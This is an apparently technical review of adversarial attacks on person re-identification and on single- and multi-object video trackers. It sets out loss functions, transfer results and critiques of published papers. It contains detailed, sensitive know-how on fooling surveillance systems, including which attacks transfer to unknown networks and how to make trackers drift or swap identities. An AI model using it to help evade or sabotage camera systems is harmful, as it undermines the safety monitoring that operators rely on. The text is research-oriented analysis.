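$$L=\max\big(0,\ \lVert f(\hat a)-f(\hat n)\rVert_2-\lVert f(\hat a)-f(\hat p)\rVert_2+m\big)$$

Here $\hat a$ and $\hat p$ are altered pictures of the same person, $\hat n$ is an altered picture of someone else, and $m$ is now a margin. If $\hat n$ is at distance 1.2 from $\hat a$, $\hat p$ is at distance 0.5, and the margin is 1, the loss is 1.7. The loss reaches zero only when $\hat p$ is at least 1 farther from $\hat a$ than $\hat n$ is. The 2020 attack applies this loss to the hardest cases in each batch, which are the most distant picture of someone else and the nearest picture of the same person.

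Other loss terms keep the change from being noticeable. One compares contrast and structure between the original and the altered picture at several scales. Another comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered pictures from real ones, so the generator has to produce pictures that pass as real.

*Look Closer to Your Enemy*, whose white-box results against TransReID appear above, keeps most of this design and adds what Wang and colleagues call teacher-student mimicking. They freeze part of a re-ID network and train a memory on top of it that stores one vector, called a prototype, for each person in the training set. The generator retrieves a different person's prototype and uses it to shape the perturbation, so that the picture acquires features the network associates with that person. Wang and colleagues expect these associations to hold across networks and datasets.

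Their tests give this explanation little support. One version of the memory recognised people with a rank-1 accuracy of 61.3% and another with 85.2%, yet the attacks left the target network, AlignedReID, with almost the same rank-1 accuracy, 5.5% in one case and 5.6% in the other. Building the memory from a different network than the target also made no obvious difference, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the strength of the attack loss. The older mis-ranking loss may therefore account for most of the attack's strength.

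Wang and colleagues report that their attack works about as well on unseen networks and datasets as it does in white-box tests, with pixel changes of up to 16. They also tried to alter pictures so that a model would match them to a chosen person, and report a "target consistency" of 78.6% for AlignedReID and 45.0% for TransReID. That score measures whether pictures altered to match the same person resemble one another, not whether they match real photographs of that person, as an impersonator would need them to.

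### One pattern for every picture

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every image. It can't exploit the details of any one image, so the attacker has to find a pattern that works on many, which should help it work on new images. It also takes no computing to apply. But the pattern is tied to the pixel grid of the cropped image, so a detector that draws its boxes slightly differently would shift the pattern relative to the body.

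In 2021, Ding and colleagues published MUAP, a universal re-ID attack designed to disrupt the order of a whole result list instead of changing one distance at a time. They also added a penalty meant to keep the attack pattern from depending too much on one network.

### Rehearsing the move to another dataset

Meta-learning trains the generator to produce attacks that transfer. In Subramanyam's version, each round starts with a trial update of the generator on one dataset, such as Market-1501, then measures the attack's loss on a second dataset, MSMT-17, and adjusts the generator to reduce it. An attack that works only on the first dataset's cameras does not reduce this second loss.

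Subramanyam tested the result on a third dataset, DukeMTMC-reID, with pixel changes of up to 16 and a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The target ResNet-50 had a rank-1 accuracy of 78.3% on clean pictures. The generator reduced this to 24.86% without meta-learning and to 7.49% with it. Results were almost the same for MLFN, a different architecture, whose accuracy fell from 81.1% to 24.10% without meta-learning and to 7.4% with it. The attack was less effective against HACNN, the attention network from the earlier tests, whose accuracy fell from 80.1% to 58.48% without meta-learning and to 58.97% with it.

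Subramanyam suggests that ResNet-50 may be too basic a surrogate for attacking HACNN, or that HACNN's different building blocks are the cause. The building blocks can't be the full explanation, because the meta-learned attack cut HACNN's rank-1 accuracy to 6.55% on the same dataset when the surrogate was AlignedReID, which is itself usually built on ResNet-50. The choice of surrogate can evidently matter more than the training method.

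The choice of second dataset also affects how well the attack works. In a comparison on PCB, a network that embeds horizontal strips of the body separately, rank-1 accuracy was 84.47% on clean images. With the limit set to 8, an earlier meta-learned attack that used PersonX, a set of computer-generated people, reduced it to 39.9%. Subramanyam's attack reduced it to 31.70% with PersonX and to 21.85% with MSMT-17, which shows real people. Switching to real people therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than switching methods did.

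Subramanyam's method also uses a mask that turns down the pixels with the largest gradients before the image enters the generator, to stop the generator from relying on the features most salient to the surrogate. The reported 42.10% improvement against MLFN is relative. The attack had already reduced rank-1 accuracy to 3.23% without the mask, and adding the mask lowered it to 1.87%. The mask made more difference when the generator was trained on MSMT-17 and the target networks on Market-1501, where it lowered HACNN's rank-1 accuracy from 39.34% to 23.66%.

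Transfer between two datasets can also be stronger in one direction. A generator trained on MSMT-17 with the mask reduced OSNet's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 94.2% to 33.07%. Training on Market-1501 and attacking on MSMT-17 reduced it only from 74.9% to 56.11%. Subramanyam attributes this to the smaller size of Market-1501, which has 32,688 images to MSMT-17's 126,441. A large and varied collection of pedestrian images seems to help an attacker considerably even without identity labels, since the MSMT-17 attack trained without them still reduced OSNet's accuracy to 47.56%.

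### Attacking clothes, hair and shoes separately

A vision-language model places images and text in one embedding space, so a photograph of a woman in a red coat lies near a sentence that describes her. CLIP learned to do this from 400 million captioned images. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* exploits this shared space by attacking CLIP-ReID, the re-identification version of CLIP, as well as the surrogate model.

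The Attribute-aware Prompt Attack (AP-Attack) starts with a sentence that has five blanks, for upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and anything the person carries. Five small networks each convert the picture's embedding into an invented word for one blank, a list of numbers that the text half of the model can process like an ordinary word. Training adjusts the five networks until the completed sentence's embedding is close to those of pictures of the right person and far from those of pictures of others.

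The attacker then freezes them and trains a generator, of the same design as in the mis-ranking attack, with a loss for each blank $i$:

$$L_i=\max\big(0,\ \lVert S'_i-S^{n}_i\rVert_2-\lVert S'_i-S_i\rVert_2+\alpha\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the invented word for the original picture, $S'_i$ is the one for the altered picture, $S^n_i$ is the least similar word from the other pictures in the batch, and $\alpha$ is a margin. This is the mis-ranking loss applied to words. The full loss is the sum of the five word losses and a sixth of the same form for the surrogate's own embeddings. If the perturbation changes the word for the coat but not the one for the shoes, the loss for the shoes stays high, so training keeps pushing the generator to change that word too. An attack on the overall embedding may instead concentrate on one distinctive feature, which another network might weigh differently.

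The evidence that the five blanks separate the attributes is weaker. All five networks receive the same embedding of the whole picture, and only the wording of the sentence distinguishes them. As evidence of separation, the paper gives examples in which the invented words lie close to sensible descriptions, and shows a perturbation that covers more of the body than one made without the separate attributes.

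The same experiments give the most useful comparison of transfer methods, because every attack used the same surrogate and the same perturbation limit of 8/255. The surrogate was IDE, a plain re-ID classifier, trained on DukeMTMC-reID. The first column below gives the average mAP of IDE networks trained on three other datasets (MSMT-17, Market-1501 and CUHK03). The second gives the average for eight different networks trained on DukeMTMC-reID, and the third for the same eight designs trained on Market-1501. The clean averages differ between columns, so figures are comparable only within a column.

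| Attack | New dataset | New architecture | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| MetaAttack (meta-learned) | 3.7% | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| Mis-ranking | 17.7% | 17.5% | 43.1% |
| MUAP (universal) | 10.3% | 19.9% | 39.8% |
| AP-Attack | 5.7% | 6.9% | 21.2% |

MetaAttack is the clearest example of an attack that transfers well to new datasets but poorly to new architectures. It was the strongest attack on new datasets, but on average it left most of the accuracy intact on new architectures. (The comparison leaves out the colour manipulation in its full version.) Its effect also varied widely between models. When both the dataset and the architecture were new, it cut the mAP of BOT, which like the surrogate builds on a ResNet, from 85.4% to 26.3%, but that of TransReID only from 86.6% to 80.0%. A study that tests only architectures closely related to the surrogate's will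 therefore overstate how well its attack transfers.

The fixed pattern also did slightly better than the mis-ranking generator when both the pictures and the network were new, even though the generator tailors its perturbation to each picture. Apparently a generator can overfit to the pictures it trained on as well as to the network.

AP-Attack has the best result in two of the three columns by a wide margin, but unlike the older re-ID attacks, it also used CLIP-ReID. CLIP-ReID is a transformer, so the attacker was in effect working on two quite different networks at once. With the surrogate alone, the average mAP in the last column would have been 45.8%. Adding CLIP-ReID's embedding of the whole picture lowered it to 27.9%, while using a whole-sentence embedding instead lowered it to 25.9% and using separate attributes lowered it to 21.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a second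 network, and a smaller part came from splitting the description into attributes.

Transformers resisted the attack best. TransReID kept an mAP of 38.0% and PAT, another transformer, kept 35.4%, while HACNN dropped to 10.3%. The rank-1 accuracy of a CLIP-ReID model trained on Market-1501 fell from 95.5% to 40.8%. That of PASS, a self-supervised network, fell much further, from 96.3% to 14.3%, which is odd because the attacker had trained against a model closely related to the CLIP-ReID one.

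### Frequency changes transfer less well

Sattar and colleagues also computed their frequency-domain attack on a ResNet-50 and tested it on DenseNet and HRNet, using Market-1501 and a smaller indoor dataset. This tests transfer only to new architectures. Accuracy fell on both networks, but Sattar and colleagues call the black-box effect "comparatively limited" and suggest attacking several surrogates together.

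That result fits poorly with their explanation of why the attack works so well white-box. Of their five variants, the one that changes the whole frequency spectrum did the most damage to ResNet-50 on Market-1501. They attribute this to texture, which convolutional networks rely on heavily and which the attack disturbs across the entire picture. But DenseNet and HRNet are also convolutional networks, so if a shared dependence on texture were the main reason, the attack should have transferred to them fairly well. More likely, the attack follows one network's gradient, as pixel attacks do, and working in the frequency domain does not prevent it from overfitting to that network. Changes made in the frequency domain may be harder to see, but there is no good reason yet to prefer them for attacking an unknown system.

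### Other sensors

Colour cameras produce poor pictures in the dark, so some sites add infrared cameras. A cross-modality re-ID system matches a colour picture of a person to an infrared picture of the same person, and a multi-modality system combines pictures from several sensors into one embedding. A perturbation built on colour pictures may not fool either system. For example, it can raise a pixel's red value while lowering its blue value, which has no equivalent in an infrared picture with one brightness value per pixel.

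The Modality Unified Attack aims to work on single-, cross- and multi-modality systems alike, for an attacker who doesn't know which kind a site has. In four sets of tests, it removed an average of 55.9%, 24.4%, 49.0% and 62.7% of mAP, so about three quarters of the accuracy survived in the set where it was least effective. AP-Attack removed an average of 72.4% on new architectures and a new dataset, but those targets all used colour pictures, so the two attacks' results are not directly comparable.

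### Searching by description

Text-to-image person search ranks stored pictures by how well they match a written description, such as "a man in a yellow coat". An operator can use it when a witness has described the person but no picture is available. *R²TUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacks such systems by altering the stored pictures.

The attack takes a picture and a false description. A network blends the description into the picture over several layers and reconstructs the result. The perturbation is the difference between the reconstruction and the original. "Push-pull" losses move the altered picture away from its true description and towards the false one in the embedding space. Matching losses lower the model's estimate that the picture matches the true description and raise its estimate that the picture matches the false one.

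The perturbation also has to stay within its limit. The usual method cuts off every value beyond $\epsilon$, but then small changes to an oversized value have no effect on the output, so training gets no signal from them. *R²TUA* replaces the cut-off with a smooth function:

$$C(x)=\frac{\epsilon x}{\left(\epsilon^{2n}+x^{2n}\right)^{1/2n}}$$

With $n=10$, the value the attack uses, a change of exactly $\epsilon$ becomes $0.966\,\epsilon$, and the slope there is about 0.48. At twice the limit, the slope is below one millionth, which is effectively zero, so the benefit must come from values close to the limit. The attack's training also starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually, so perhaps few values end up far outside it.

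The main test used RaSa, a text-search network, on CUHK-PEDES, a set of pedestrian pictures with written descriptions. For comparison, a RaSa retrained with random noise found the right person first in 75.82% of searches on clean pictures. After a white-box attack on the ordinary RaSa, searches with true descriptions found the right person first only 0.11% of the time, and searches with false descriptions succeeded 89.43% of the time. Replacing the smooth cut-off with the ordinary one changed these figures to 2.21% and 79.54%, so the smooth cut-off mostly helps with impersonation.

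A false description thus worked more reliably on altered pictures than a true one did on clean pictures. This makes sense because a witness's description may fit several people in yellow coats, while the attacker alters the picture to fit one particular description.

The attacker loses much of this control when the target is a different model. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the attack on APTM, another text-search network, and used it against the noise-trained RaSa. The success rate of searches with true descriptions still fell sharply, from 75.82% to 21.82%, but false descriptions now succeeded in only 24.76% of searches. The retraining may account for some of the difference. But some loss of control is to be expected, because the attack has to move the picture to a precise spot in an unfamiliar embedding space, while hiding someone only requires moving the picture away from where it was.

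### Has anyone tried this on a commercial system?

None of these studies tested a commercial re-ID system. *R²TUA* comes closest, with a test on an online Baidu service that estimates a person's age, gender and clothing from a picture. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the service gave inconsistent labels for the lower-body clothing. At 16/255, it also got the gender wrong. The paper takes this as confirmation that the attack works on a real-world system, but it shows only one example and reports no error rate, and the service labels attributes rather than comparing one person with another.

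The unseen networks in the other tests were all published research models trained on the same few public datasets, which an attacker can study freely. A vendor's network may have been trained on private footage and may process images differently. The best available guide to attacks on such a network is the set of results where both the architecture and the dataset were new to the attacker, though these probably overstate how well the attacks would work.

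## Pulling a single-target tracker off its target

A single-object tracker searches each frame around its predicted position in the previous frame, so it can keep failing after an attacker stops altering the video. The attacker can therefore introduce a small error that grows as tracking continues. In a re-ID search, by contrast, an altered image affects only the comparisons that involve it.

SiamFC and the later SiamRPN family are called Siamese trackers because the same network processes both the template and the search area. SiamFC outputs one grid of similarity scores. SiamRPN trackers output two maps, one that scores many candidate boxes and another that gives four numbers for each candidate to correct its centre, width and height. An attacker can lower the score at the target's true location, raise the score somewhere else, or shift and shrink the predicted box.

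### How one error leads to the next

SiamFC discourages large jumps by blending each score with a cosine window, which is highest at the centre of the search area and falls to zero at the edge. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *STA*, identify this window as a weakness. It normally suppresses look-alikes far from the target's last position, but when the target's own score is low, it favours whatever lies at the centre. A position with similarity score $s$, at distance $d$ from the centre, ends up with

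$$s_{\text{final}}=(1-c)\,s+c\left[0.5+0.5\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{M-1}\right)\right]$$

where $c$ is the weight of the window and $M$ is the number of positions across the map.

In one row of SiamFC's 17-by-17 score grid, the woman on the concourse moves two cells right of centre between frames because the camera's frame rate is low. She scores 0.8, and the background at the centre scores 0.3. Blending these scores with a window that favours the centre, with the window's weight $c$ at 0.3, raises hers to 0.82 and the background's to 0.51, so the tracker follows her. If an attack lowers her original score to 0.35, her blended score is 0.50 and the tracker stays at the centre.

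In the next frame she is four cells from the centre, and her score must beat the background's by 0.21, up from 0.06 at two cells. The required lead rises to 0.37 at six cells and 0.43 at eight, the edge of the grid. If the attack stops after three frames, her normal lead of 0.5 is still just enough to bring the tracker back to her. If it lasts four, she is off the grid by the fifth frame and her score can no longer bring it back.

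Shrinking the box has a similar effect. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, point out that trackers set the size of the search area in proportion to the target's size in the previous frame. If an attack shrank the box by 10% per frame, the search area would be about a third as wide after ten frames ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$), and the woman would not have to walk nearly as far to leave it. In one of their example videos, the tracker quickly lost its target and found it again only when the target happened to return to its earlier location.

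Wu and colleagues tested the first of these effects on computer-rendered objects. Their attack, STA, computes a surface texture that makes two pictures of the same object score as dissimilar. This is harder than making an altered picture differ from a clean one, because the template also shows the altered texture. For a model car, the highest similarity score fell from 0.8 to 0.32. In the test video, the car crosses a bridge and passes behind five columns. All three trackers followed the unaltered car without trouble. With the altered car, SiamFC and a SiamRPN-type tracker drifted off completely after the first column, and the third tracker's box became much less accurate whenever a column hid the car. The texture had lowered the score enough for an ordinary obstruction to cause these failures.

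### Raising a false peak

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator, the Fast Attack Network (FAN), to move SiamFC's highest score away from the centre. Like the re-ID generators, it produces a perturbation in a single pass, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

Its "drift loss" has two parts. The first compares the peak score in the central region, where the target should be, with the peak outside it:

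$$L_{\text{score}}=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{centre}}\log\left(1+e^{-s_p}\right)-\max_{p\,\in\,\text{outside}}\log\left(1+e^{s_p}\right)$$

Liang and colleagues want the outer peak to exceed the central one. Taken literally, though, minimizing this formula raises both peaks, so the first term probably has the wrong sign in print. The second part of the loss pushes the two peaks apart:

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{\delta+\lVert p_{\text{centre}}-p_{\text{outside}}\rVert_2}-\xi$$

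Here $p_{\text{centre}}$ and $p_{\text{outside}}$ are the positions of the peaks, $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\xi$ is a constant. The fraction is 0.5 when the peaks are two cells apart and 0.125 when they are eight apart.

Liang and colleagues tested FAN on two editions of OTB, a general tracking benchmark. On OTB2013, SiamFC's average overlap with the true box fell from 0.53 to 0.14. Its precision, the share of frames in which the predicted centre is close to the true one, fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Results under attack were almost the same on OTB2015, at 0.15 and 0.18. The VOT benchmarks restart the tracker each time it loses the target, so the number of losses is the better measure there. On VOT2018, that number rose from 48 to 246.

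They also tried the fast gradient sign method and an iterative gradient attack, each of which lowered the OTB2013 scores by only 2–3%. They conclude that attacks designed for image recognition don't suit tracking. However, the loss they gave these attacks simply reversed the labels on the response map. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SPARK*, used a loss that reflects how the tracker chooses a box:

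$$f=y_{\text{true}}-\max_{i\,:\,\text{no overlap}}y_i$$

The loss $f$ is the score of the true box minus the highest score of any candidate that doesn't overlap it. When $f$ is negative, the tracker ranks a false candidate above the true box. With this loss, an ordinary iterative attack cut the precision of a SiamRPN tracker on OTB2015 from 85.3% to 13.2%. Although the trackers compared differ, the loss seems to matter far more than whether a generator or an iterative method produces the perturbation.

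Guo and colleagues' own method, SPARK, exploits the similarity between neighbouring frames. It starts from the previous frame's perturbation and adds a small increment:

$$E_t=E_{t-1}+\epsilon_t$$

A penalty keeps most of each increment at zero. The attack takes ten gradient steps in the first frame and two in each later one, then restarts after 30 frames. Against a tracker that used AlexNet, a small, old network, it cut precision by 78.9 points. It changed each pixel value by an average of 1.04 on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 2.17 for the ordinary iterative attack. Precision fell less for trackers with larger networks, by 54.1 points with MobileNetV2 and 29.8 with ResNet-50.

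SPARK's average change is small, but some of its changes are large. Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, varied SPARK's per-pixel limit from 2.55 to 40.8 and found that the damage on UAV123, a benchmark of drone footage, did not change. In their pseudocode, the attack clips the new perturbation and then adds the sum of earlier ones, so the limit doesn't bound the total change. In one test video, between 7 and 14 frames had a structural similarity to the originals below 50%, where 100% means identical pictures. SPARK's limit is therefore not comparable with the strict per-pixel limits in most re-ID attacks.

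### Cooling the true location and shrinking the box

Yan and colleagues call the score map a heatmap, and the "cooling" part of their attack lowers the score of the hot region where the target is. They trained a generator against SiamRPN++, a version of SiamRPN with a deeper network. The generator first finds the cells where the tracker thinks the target is on a clean frame. In those cells, it lowers the target score $f_+$ relative to the background score $f_-$, along with the numbers $R_w$ and $R_h$ that set the box's width and height:

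$$L_C=\frac{1}{N}\max(f_+-f_-,\,m_c)$$

$$L_S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\,\in\,\{w,h\}}\max(R_k,\,m_k)$$

$N$ is the number of search areas in a training batch, and the sum in $L_S$ runs over width and height. The margins $m_c$, $m_w$ and $m_h$ set a floor on the loss so that the generator can't keep lowering it by adding stronger noise long after the tracker has failed. Another term penalizes the total size of the perturbation.

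Yan and colleagues tested the template and search areas separately, so their results are the clearest evidence of which one an attacker should alter. The table gives the tracker's average overlap with the true box on OTB2015 and on LaSOT, a benchmark of much longer videos.

| Altered images | OTB2015 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.696 | 0.496 |
| Template only | 0.527 | 0.393 |
| Search areas only | 0.349 | 0.180 |
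| Both | 0.324 | 0.168 |

An attacker who already controls the search areas thus gains little by also changing the template. Changing only the template takes one edit per video, but that faint change has to keep working in every later frame.

The shrinking loss helped when the attack changed the search areas but hurt when it changed only the template. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the template attack, where a third goal makes it harder to lower the score while keeping the noise faint.

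Strong random noise reduced the overlap on OTB2015 to 0.389, doing nearly as much damage as the search-area attack. The computed perturbation's main advantage is that it is much harder to see. A slightly wrong box may do little harm to an operator watching the screen, but a drone that estimates its distance from the box's size can react badly.

### Steering the tracker along a chosen path

With the attacks above, the tracker may end up anywhere. An attacker who wants it to follow a particular path has to make the chosen position look like the target in every frame. FAN does this with an "embedding loss":

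$$L_{\text{embed}}=\lVert\varphi(q+G(q))-\varphi(e)\rVert_2$$

Here $\varphi$ extracts the network's features, $q$ is the template or a search image, and $G(q)$ is the perturbation. The image $e$ shows the chosen area with random noise in place of the object. Training moves the features of both the template and the chosen area towards those of the same noise, so the tracker matches the template to that area. The perturbation is noticeably stronger than in the untargeted attack.

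The evidence that this version of FAN works is weak. Liang and colleagues report a precision of 0.41 for following the chosen path on OTB2013 and 0.42 on OTB2015. They describe the path as the reverse of the true one and compute each box as $2b_{t-1}-b_t$, where $b_t$ is the true box in frame $t$. If the formula is right as printed, the distance between the path and the target is only twice the target's movement since the previous frame. A target that moves less than 10 pixels per frame would then stay within the 20 pixels of the path that they count as success, so an unattacked tracker could succeed in many frames.

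Guo and colleagues used random paths with steps of 1 to 10 pixels. On OTB2015, SPARK brought the AlexNet tracker within 20 pixels of the chosen position in 74.6% of frames, but only 23.8% with ResNet-50.

In *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) train two fixed patterns against the SiamFC++ tracker and reuse them without new computation for each video. They add one pattern to the template. The other is a small translucent patch that acts as a fake target, and they place it in each search image where they want the tracker to go. They train the patterns to make the tracker's output match the patch's position and size.

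On OTB2015, the tracker's overlap with the real target fell from 0.642 to 0.063, while its overlap with the fake target was 0.759. On LaSOT, its overlap was 0.525 with the real target before the attack and 0.691 with the fake one during it. By this measure, the tracker followed the patch more closely than it had followed the real object on both datasets. But the patch moved alongside the real target, with only two pixels between their boxes, so it was always well inside the search area. Leading a tracker far away should also be possible, since the search area follows the patch, but these scores don't measure that.

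The patch is mainly responsible for drawing the tracker to the fake target. On the GOT-10k benchmark, an opaque patch used with a clean template produced an overlap of 0.78 with the fake target, compared with 0.84 for the full attack. However, the clean template still matched the real target, and the tracker's overlap with that target was 0.23 instead of 0.15. Altering the template lowers the real target's score, which makes it easier for a fainter patch to outscore it.

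### What each attack has to alter

The IoU attack in the last row of this table is a black-box method from 2021. The times come from different computers, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Attack | Main effect | What it alters | Computing during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA | Lowers the true score | The object's texture, so both template and search frames | None once the texture exists |
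| FAN, untargeted | Raises a false peak | Search frames | 10 ms per frame |
| FAN, targeted | Raises a chosen location | Template and search frames | 10 ms per image |
| Cooling-shrinking | Lowers the true score and shrinks the box | Template, search frames or both | Under 9 ms per frame, under 3 ms for the template |
| SPARK | Raises a false or chosen candidate | Search frames | 62 ms per frame |
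| Universal fake target | Lowers the true score and raises a chosen location | Template and search frames | Only adding the patterns |
| IoU attack | Moves the predicted box | Whole video frames | Repeated queries to the tracker |

The tracker stores the template when the operator marks the target. An attacker who gains access to the stream later can therefore change only the search frames, unless they can also reach the stored template. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so SPARK would have fallen behind live video on its test computer.

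SPARK normally also uses the template and the tracker's last predicted position. Guo and colleagues tested it without each in turn. In the first test, they ran a detector on the first frame and guessed that the target was the object nearest the centre. Precision still fell by 71.0 points. In the second, they based the attack on a second tracker's predictions and spread the perturbation over the whole frame, and precision fell by 67.7 points. Hiding which object the operator has marked is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who has the tracker's weights.

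All of these researchers used benchmarks of general objects except Wu and colleagues, who rendered objects such as a car and a rabbit. Li and colleagues count 22 object classes in OTB2015, 70 in LaSOT and 150 in the GOT-10k validation set. These include people, but the scores are averaged over all classes, so we can't tell from them whether a tracker loses a person more easily than a car. A crowd probably helps the attacker, because passers-by already resemble the template and a smaller perturbation would create a false peak on one of them.

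### Without the tracker's weights

All the attacks so far use the weights of the tracker they target or of a similar one, and their effect on other trackers varies widely. FAN, which Liang and colleagues trained on SiamFC, reduced SiamRPN's overlap score on OTB2013 by 55% and SiamRPN++'s by 33%. On LaSOT, Yan and colleagues' attack reduced the overlap of the tracker it was trained on by 64% but that of three other trackers by only 12–14%, although they say it transfers well.

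SPARK's perturbations transferred even worse. Between SiamRPN trackers that differed only in their underlying network, they usually cut precision by 2 to 8 points, and at most by 16.1. The targeted version hit the chosen position in 6.2–6.7% of frames for every pair of networks. These hits seem accidental, because the rate barely varied and the random path can pass close to the real target.

SPARK was more effective against trackers that update themselves from their own recent results. Guo and colleagues added such updating to the three SiamRPN trackers and attacked them with perturbations made for the original versions. The ResNet-50 tracker lost 37.1 points instead of 29.8, and the MobileNetV2 tracker lost 56.8 instead of 54.1, while the AlexNet tracker's loss barely changed. A self-updating tracker that has drifted learns from the wrong part of the image, whereas SiamFC keeps a fixed template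 that the attack does not alter.

The IoU attack needs no weights and no substitute network. It adds noise to a frame, looks at the box that the tracker returns, and searches for noise that lowers a combined overlap score:

$$S_{\text{IoU}}=\lambda S_{\text{spatial}}+(1-\lambda)S_{\text{temporal}}$$

The first term is the overlap between the tracker's boxes with and without the noise, and the second is the overlap between its current and previous boxes. The attacker therefore has to run the tracker several times on the same frame, which a live surveillance system is unlikely to allow. The attack can also be slow. In the reproducibility study, Nokabadi and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to finish one video in 48 hours, but when restarted from different random noise, it moved on to the next video in under two hours.

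On GOT-10k, this attack removed about 10% of SiamRPN's average overlap and 18% of that of DaSiamRPN, a related tracker.

### Do transformer trackers resist better?

Most of these attacks rely on a list of scored candidate boxes, which newer trackers may not produce. In a transformer tracker, features of the template and the search area interact inside the network. TransT, an early example, still scores candidates, but MixFormer and ROMTrack predict a single box directly. An attacker can't apply SPARK's loss to these two because it compares the true box's score with those of other candidates. RTAA, a white-box attack from 2020, can't be used on them either because it reverses the candidates' labels and alters their coordinates.

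In the reproducibility study, Nokabadi and colleagues could therefore test MixFormer and ROMTrack only with the IoU attack and with perturbations that Yan and colleagues' generator had made for SiamRPN++. Both trackers kept most of their accuracy. The study concludes that stronger interaction between template and search area makes a tracker more robust, but its results are mixed. ROMTrack, which has the most interaction, lost the least overlap to the transferred perturbations but lost more than MixFormer to the IoU attack (18% against 10%). Two older trackers without transformers, DiMP and PrDiMP, lost only about 9% to the IoU attack.

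These tests left open whether the newer trackers were robust or the attacks were just unsuited to them. *TrackPGD* (Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) builds its attack on a different output, the mask in which some trackers label each pixel as target or background. It treats the previous frame's mask as correct and uses a loss that moves the new mask away from it and towards its inverse. The loss also corrects for background pixels far outnumbering target pixels.

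On VOT2022, TrackPGD cut the expected average overlap of MixFormerM, a version of MixFormer with masks, from 0.59 to 0.02. However, MixFormerM draws its masks with a separate network, and TrackPGD altered only that network's input. The result therefore shows that an attacker can ruin the mask, but it is little evidence about whether the attack affects the transformer that follows the target. OSTrackSTS, another transformer tracker with a separate mask network, still followed the target for about as long as before, although its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.31.

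TransT-SEG is a fairer test because a single network produces both its box and its mask. On GOT-10k, TrackPGD reduced the average overlap of TransT-SEG's boxes from 0.719 to 0.139, a slightly smaller drop than SPARK and RTAA caused. TrackPGD also works on RTS, which has no transformer, though it left RTS with an overlap of 0.292.

The attack in *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) needs only the one box that every such tracker predicts. It creates many randomly shifted and resized copies of that box, keeps the ones closest to it, and measures how far their coordinates are from the prediction. The attacker uses the gradient of this difference to change the search area. The table shows average overlap on GOT-10k, combining these results with those of the reproducibility study. TransT-M is a later version of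 TransT, and a dash marks a combination that the researchers did not or could not test.

| Tracker | No attack | Cooling-shrinking, transferred | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA | ABBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN (no transformer) | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.279 | 0.032 | – |
| TransT | 0.723 | 0.679 | 0.532 | 0.137 | 0.048 | – |
| TransT-M | 0.734 | 0.683 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.027 |
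| MixFormer | 0.696 | 0.638 | 0.625 | – | – | 0.002 |
| ROMTrack | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.597 | – | – | 0.006 |

MixFormer and ROMTrack had seemed the most robust trackers, but they lost almost all their tracking performance once an attacker could use their gradients. They had evidently resisted earlier attacks because the attackers lacked a suitable loss function. SPARK also did more damage to TransT than to the older SiamRPN, which is further evidence that a transformer alone gives little protection.

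ABBG's changes are more visible than SPARK's. On TransT-M, the altered search areas had a structural similarity of 89.5% to the originals, against 94.4% for SPARK and 60.1% for RTAA. All three attacks need the tracker's weights. Among attacks that don't, the IoU attack was the strongest in the table against MixFormer and ROMTrack. It removed less than 9% of ROMTrack's overlap score on UAV123. Nokabadi and colleagues had raised its noise limit above the original setting, but capped the number of steps to save time.

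## Making a multi-person tracker swap identities by altering the video

Unlike a single-object tracker, a multi-object tracker runs a detector over the whole of each frame, so it finds everyone again as soon as the attacker stops altering the video. An attacker who wants to cause lasting errors therefore has to make the tracker assign a correct box to the wrong track. Researchers have found several ways to do this by altering only a few frames.

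### Why hiding a person for a few frames often fails

When an attack hides the woman on the concourse from the detector, the tracker keeps her track for a while and resumes it if she reappears near her predicted position.

Jia and colleagues (2020) state that deleting a track this way requires a success rate of at least 98% over 60 consecutive frames. The figure comes from 59/60, or 98.3%. If frames are independent, this is too low, because a 95% chance of 60 successes in a row requires a success rate of 99.9% per frame.

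That calculation assumes the attacker gets only one try, but an attacker can try many times on someone who stands on a concourse for minutes. If an attack succeeds in 95% of frames, again treated as independent, it takes about 414 frames on average to get 60 successes in a row, or 14 seconds at 30 frames per second. A car that passes the camera in two seconds is in view for only 60 frames, which is enough for one try.

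Jia and colleagues took the 60-frame limit from a recommended setting of twice the frame rate, but they note that real systems tend to use lower limits. They also tested a limit of five frames, for which the same calculation gives 80%.

The attack can also succeed without the track expiring. In their tests, hiding a car for fewer than 60 frames worked up to about 25% of the time. If the car changed heading while hidden, it could end up too far from its predicted position for the tracker to resume the track.

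Brief hiding did much worse when Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested it on pedestrians in *F&F Attack* (2023). They hid everyone in view for three frames from SORT and from ByteTrack, which also matches boxes by overlap. They hid everyone for one frame from CenterTrack, which predicts how far each person has moved since the previous frame and has no Kalman filter. Only 0.35% to 4.02% of people had a different identity number afterwards.

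### Giving a track a false speed

Jia and colleagues call their attack "tracker hijacking." The attacker alters the pixels on a target so that the detector misses it and instead outputs a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker matches this false box to the target's track, and the Kalman filter treats the shift as real movement.

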